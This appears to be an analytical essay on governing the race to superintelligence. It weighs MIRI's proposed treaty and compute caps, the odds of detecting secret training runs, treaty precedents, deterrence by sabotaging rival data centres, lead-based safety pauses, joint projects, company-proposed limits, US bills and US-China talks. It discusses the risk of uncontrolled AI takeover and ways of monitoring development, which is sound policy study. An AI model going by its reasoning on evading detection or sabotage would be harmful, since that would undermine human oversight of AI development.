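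The draft also forbids research into better general-purpose algorithms, because models could otherwise improve without more computation. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, few enough for officials to interview many of them. Self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could "disrupt" a project that came too close to superintelligence.

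MIRI concedes that its plan would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets. It answers the objection that so much monitoring would help authoritarian governments by arguing that a superintelligence built on the present path might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but weaker if it is decades away, because people would then accept the surveillance long before they faced the greater danger it was meant to prevent.

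### How a cap wears out

Algorithmic progress steadily weakens any cap on computation. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a system that takes C operations to train today will take C/gᵗ in t years. MIRI cites an estimate that g has been about 3. Suppose that a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods. At that size the treaty would forbid it, but the size would shrink:

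| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until it fits under the 10²⁴ limit | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 | 4 |
| 3 times | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 17 | 21 |
| 1.1 times | 72 | 89 |

(The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.) A treaty that capped only computation would therefore last less than a decade if research continued to progress at its past rate. To last for a human lifetime, the ban on research has to stop nearly all progress. A single discovery could also bring several years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

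The past rate may already be out of date. One commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently rather than using more of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that most planned laws assumed capability would come from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer.

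MIRI wants the halt to begin before anyone trains a system that can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, authorities would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspection. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 is right, the halt would have to begin within about a year to follow MIRI's plan as written.

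### Catching a cheat in time

In a trust dilemma, inspectors can reassure each side only if they would find a secret project before it finishes.

Today such a project is hard to hide. Training a system with 10²⁷ operations in a year takes about 80,000 H100s and over 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city uses. If progress cut these requirements to a third each year, then after five years training the same system would take about 330 chips and less than half a megawatt, and the chips would fit in an ordinary office building.

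The length of the project matters as much as its size. If inspectors and spies have a chance q each month of finding it, the chance that they find it within m months is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

With q at 5 percent, the chance of discovery before a project finishes is 26 percent if it takes six months, 71 percent if it takes two years, and almost 100 percent if it takes ten. MIRI considered having the coalition destroy existing chips and dismantle the factories, so that a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this to preserve the use of existing AI. That decision makes the treaty easier to accept, but a country that expelled the inspectors would still have a warehouse full of chips.

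### What earlier treaties achieved

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, but had already begun setting up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992.

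This is a bad precedent for a ban on AI research. Work on germs, like work on algorithms, needs little equipment and has many innocent uses, and the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden even though it may have employed more people than MIRI thinks could contribute to superintelligence. If inspectors have a 0.5 percent chance each month of exposing a secret project, which is roughly consistent with Biopreparat's fifteen years, they have only an 11 percent chance of exposing a two-year project before it finishes. AI researchers are much easier to watch than Soviet microbiologists were. Many publish under their own names, change employers and travel, and it would be suspicious if hundreds of them suddenly stopped, but a government could recruit people whom nobody was watching.

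Nuclear treaties worked better because they covered objects inspectors could count. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. In countries without nuclear weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency tracks plutonium and uranium, and treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. It schedules its visits based on how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon.

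Like plutonium, chips are physical, expensive and hard to make, which helps with control. Aguirre proposes to enforce his caps through the handful of companies that produce them. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability, whereas better bomb design can't reduce the plutonium needed to a few grams. Inspectors can also recognize a missile by sight, but with chips they have to know what is running, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon.

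Nuclear controls have also failed at times. Before 1991 the agency's inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared but missed a large secret programme at other sites. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither failure brought immediate disaster, because the large arsenals left a margin for cheating. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would lack that margin.

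The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of the three precedents. It phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country has joined. A few companies made the chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits as it developed substitutes. Members could not trade the chemicals with non-members, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted.

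The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and payments could carry over to AI. A coalition that included the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could offer chips and AI services only to members, and MIRI suggests something similar. But training runs, unlike CFC emissions, can't be detected by sampling the air. The protocol also succeeded partly because complying cost so little, and DuPont could sell its substitute at a profit. A company that expects superintelligence to capture much of the world economy would not regard narrow AI tools as an equal replacement.

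### Threatening to sabotage a rival

States that can't agree to stop racing for superintelligence might still deter each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then hack its data centres and, if all else failed, bomb them. Each state expects this and so does not try. The paper argues that powerful states are already in this position, because data centres are easy to attack. It recommends making the position more stable with clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and agreed inspections.

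The plan needs less trust than a treaty, and it gives every state a reason to show its rivals that it isn't making a bid. But deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence in what the offender loses. Let W be the value of dominance to a state, C its loss if sabotage ends the project, and σ the chance that its rivals succeed in time. The state is better off not trying when

σ > W / (W + C).

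A state that launches a nuclear attack risks losing its own cities. If that loss would be nine times as large as the gain from winning, a 10 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter the attack. A state whose AI project is sabotaged loses some data centres and perhaps a year's work. If the gain from winning is nine times as large as that loss, deterrence requires a 90 percent chance that the sabotage works. A state that believes dominance is within reach might well accept those odds, and try again if it is sabotaged.

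Sabotage also has to come at the right moment. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of capability are imprecise. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, made a similar objection to the plan in 2025. A state that misjudges its rival's progress may attack a harmless project or attack too late. Better algorithms could also bring the rival close to superintelligence without a new data centre that satellites could photograph.

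Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected that the plan is closer to preventive war than to deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond if it is attacked, but under this plan it would strike first, against a country that has attacked nobody and may have nuclear weapons. The threat deters little if leaders doubt that anyone would carry it out, and if they believe it, they may hide their data centres, move them underground or attack first in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fears were unjustified. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If he is right, a state that fell behind would have less reason to risk such an attack.

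Sabotage delayed the Iraqi and Iranian nuclear programmes, but both then grew. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi reactor, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme that inspectors later missed. The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before. A year's delay would be valuable if states used it to negotiate. Sabotage would work as a permanent arrangement only if it succeeded every time, against projects that became smaller and better hidden.

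### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build a lead and use it for alignment does not need the rival's consent. How much a lead improves safety depends on its length, the speed of safety research, and how accurately the leader can judge its rival's progress. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

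Suppose the machine would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if the leader finished it today. In Gan's scenario, a company that gives all its computing power to safety research halves this risk every 2.9 months. A leader that knew it had exactly six months could therefore reduce the risk to about 10 percent.

Nobody knows a rival's finishing date so exactly. Suppose instead that the rival is on average L months from finishing but could finish in any month, and that its machine would carry risk d. If the leader waits t months while its own risk falls at rate r, the overall risk is

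e^(−t/L) × p₀e^(−rt) + (1 − e^(−t/L)) × d.

The first term covers the case in which the leader is still ahead at the end of the pause, and the second the case in which the rival has overtaken it. The total is lowest if the leader launches when its own risk has fallen to

d / (1 + rL).

With p₀ and d both at 40 percent, uncertainty destroys most of the benefit:

| Lead | Risk if the leader knows the exact lead | Best pause if it knows only the average | Risk after that pause |
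|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 2.3 months | 32% |
| 6 months | 10% | 3.7 months | 27% |
| 12 months | 2% | 5.7 months | 21% |
| 24 months | 0.1% | 8.0 months | 16% |

Gan's halving time is an assumption, and it may be far too short. If halving the risk takes a year, a lead known to be exactly six months lowers the risk from 40 to 28 percent, while a lead of uncertain length lowers it only to about 36 percent.

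The formula also shows that the leader gains from making its rival safer. If the follower's machine carried a 20 percent risk instead of 40, a leader with an uncertain six-month lead should pause for 6.6 months instead of 3.7, and the overall risk would fall from 27 to 16 percent. Sharing safety research with the follower would therefore help, as long as the research didn't also speed the follower up. A leader racing to dominate its rival would probably find it hard to share.

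A lead in AI development is most useful alongside an agreement, because it gives a country time to react if the other side cheats. Without an agreement, this approach relies on the leader to stop when it is closest to superintelligence, and no outsider can force it to.

### One project

If rivals built a superintelligence together, none would have to fear that another would build it first. Good imagined a single oracle under the United Nations, and Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that collaboration would reduce haste, allow more investment in safety and make conflict less likely. A joint project would also change who decides when the superintelligence is safe.

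Suppose five countries can each build a dangerous machine, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be safe. If they work separately and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 83 percent. A joint project that needs everyone's approval would go ahead only if all five made the mistake, and the chance of that is 0.2 percent. But if each partner also had a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a safe machine, the project would block it 83 percent of the time. A majority vote would make each kind of mistake about 16 percent of the time. The partners would see the same tests and share some blind spots, so the gain from extra judges would be smaller than calculated here.

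The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946 and which never took effect. It proposed that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activity, and that countries that broke the rules have no veto over their punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to lose its veto, and continued its own bomb programme. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and an AI project would face the same quarrel over who should hand over chips and models before the inspectors were in place.

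Rivals sometimes build things together. China, Russia, the United States, the European Union and others are constructing the experimental fusion reactor ITER in France, an idea that Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan endorsed in 1985. It is many years late, partly because each member insisted on making some of the parts. Delay would be less of a drawback in a project to build superintelligence. But no government has a strong reason to leave ITER with the plans and finish it alone, because nobody expects the reactor to give its owner power over the other members, as superintelligence might.

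A joint project therefore needs most of the mechanisms of a treaty, because the partners have to check that nobody is running a second project at home. It also doesn't make alignment easier, and MIRI rejects going straight to a joint project because no international body knows how to align a superintelligence either. In MIRI's draft, a globally monitored project might follow a successful halt. Citizens would also need some way to stop the project's directors from using the superintelligence to rule them.

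### Limits that the companies propose

In November 2026 the debate moved from outside critics to the companies themselves. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted shared limits on development, with perplexity as a common measure. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although he acknowledged, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Small sacrifices like this help build the confidence that rivals need to cooperate in a trust dilemma.

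A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin reports that they want every frontier company to make the same commitment, and to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They think the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argue that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and say that OpenAI's pause this year came "at a real competitive cost".

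Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's scores. He agreed with the purpose, which he sees as avoiding AI improving itself without human oversight. But he argued that perplexity is an incomplete measure that companies could easily game, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed other measures in September. It suggests tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power, with outside evaluators checking the figures. The share of research that AI performs is a more direct measure of the danger of an intelligence explosion than perplexity is, but it is harder to define, since a company could count the same project as human work or AI work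 depending on who wrote the plan. A combination of measures would be harder to game than any one of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic's willingness to publish sensitive figures suggests that some cooperation between rivals is possible. But neither company has accepted a numerical limit at which it would have to stop, and nobody yet has the power to check or punish a company that exceeds one. An agreement among competitors to hold back a product might also break American antitrust law unless the government approved it. A limit that bound just these two companies would protect the public only until the next company caught up.

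### Bills before Congress

A national law could solve that problem within the United States, because it would bind every American company at once, so none would fall behind another by obeying. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

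| Proposal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | A licensing system, under which developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

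The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the public control over development, because a rule about release doesn't stop a company from building a dangerous model and using it internally. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, which would be too late if the AI Futures Project is right.

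Passage is also far from certain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the same week, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory standards set by the government instead of by the companies (ARI, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. If he is right about the draft, a company can sincerely ask for common rules and still try to weaken them.

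The White House has acted without waiting for Congress. Its "SI Force" gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. (SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Auditors could supply some of the evidence that a limit on capability would need, though a later administration could drop an executive programme more easily than a law.

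### Washington and Beijing

American law can't bind Chinese companies, so lawmakers who fear China will keep asking why American companies should slow down. The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to resume talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former officials say such talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That motive is selfish but useful, because a government that knows more about its rival is less likely to race because it overestimates that rival's progress.

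Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade negotiations. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another exchange in November and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The commitments in them are almost the same, except that the American announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI.

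On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, the November talks were still to come. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

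These announcements don't limit what either country may build. They resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which starts with transparency and confidence-building because arms control has usually developed in steps. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. A training run is harder to detect from abroad than an explosion in the air, so a limit on AI would need the kind of inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on in 1963.
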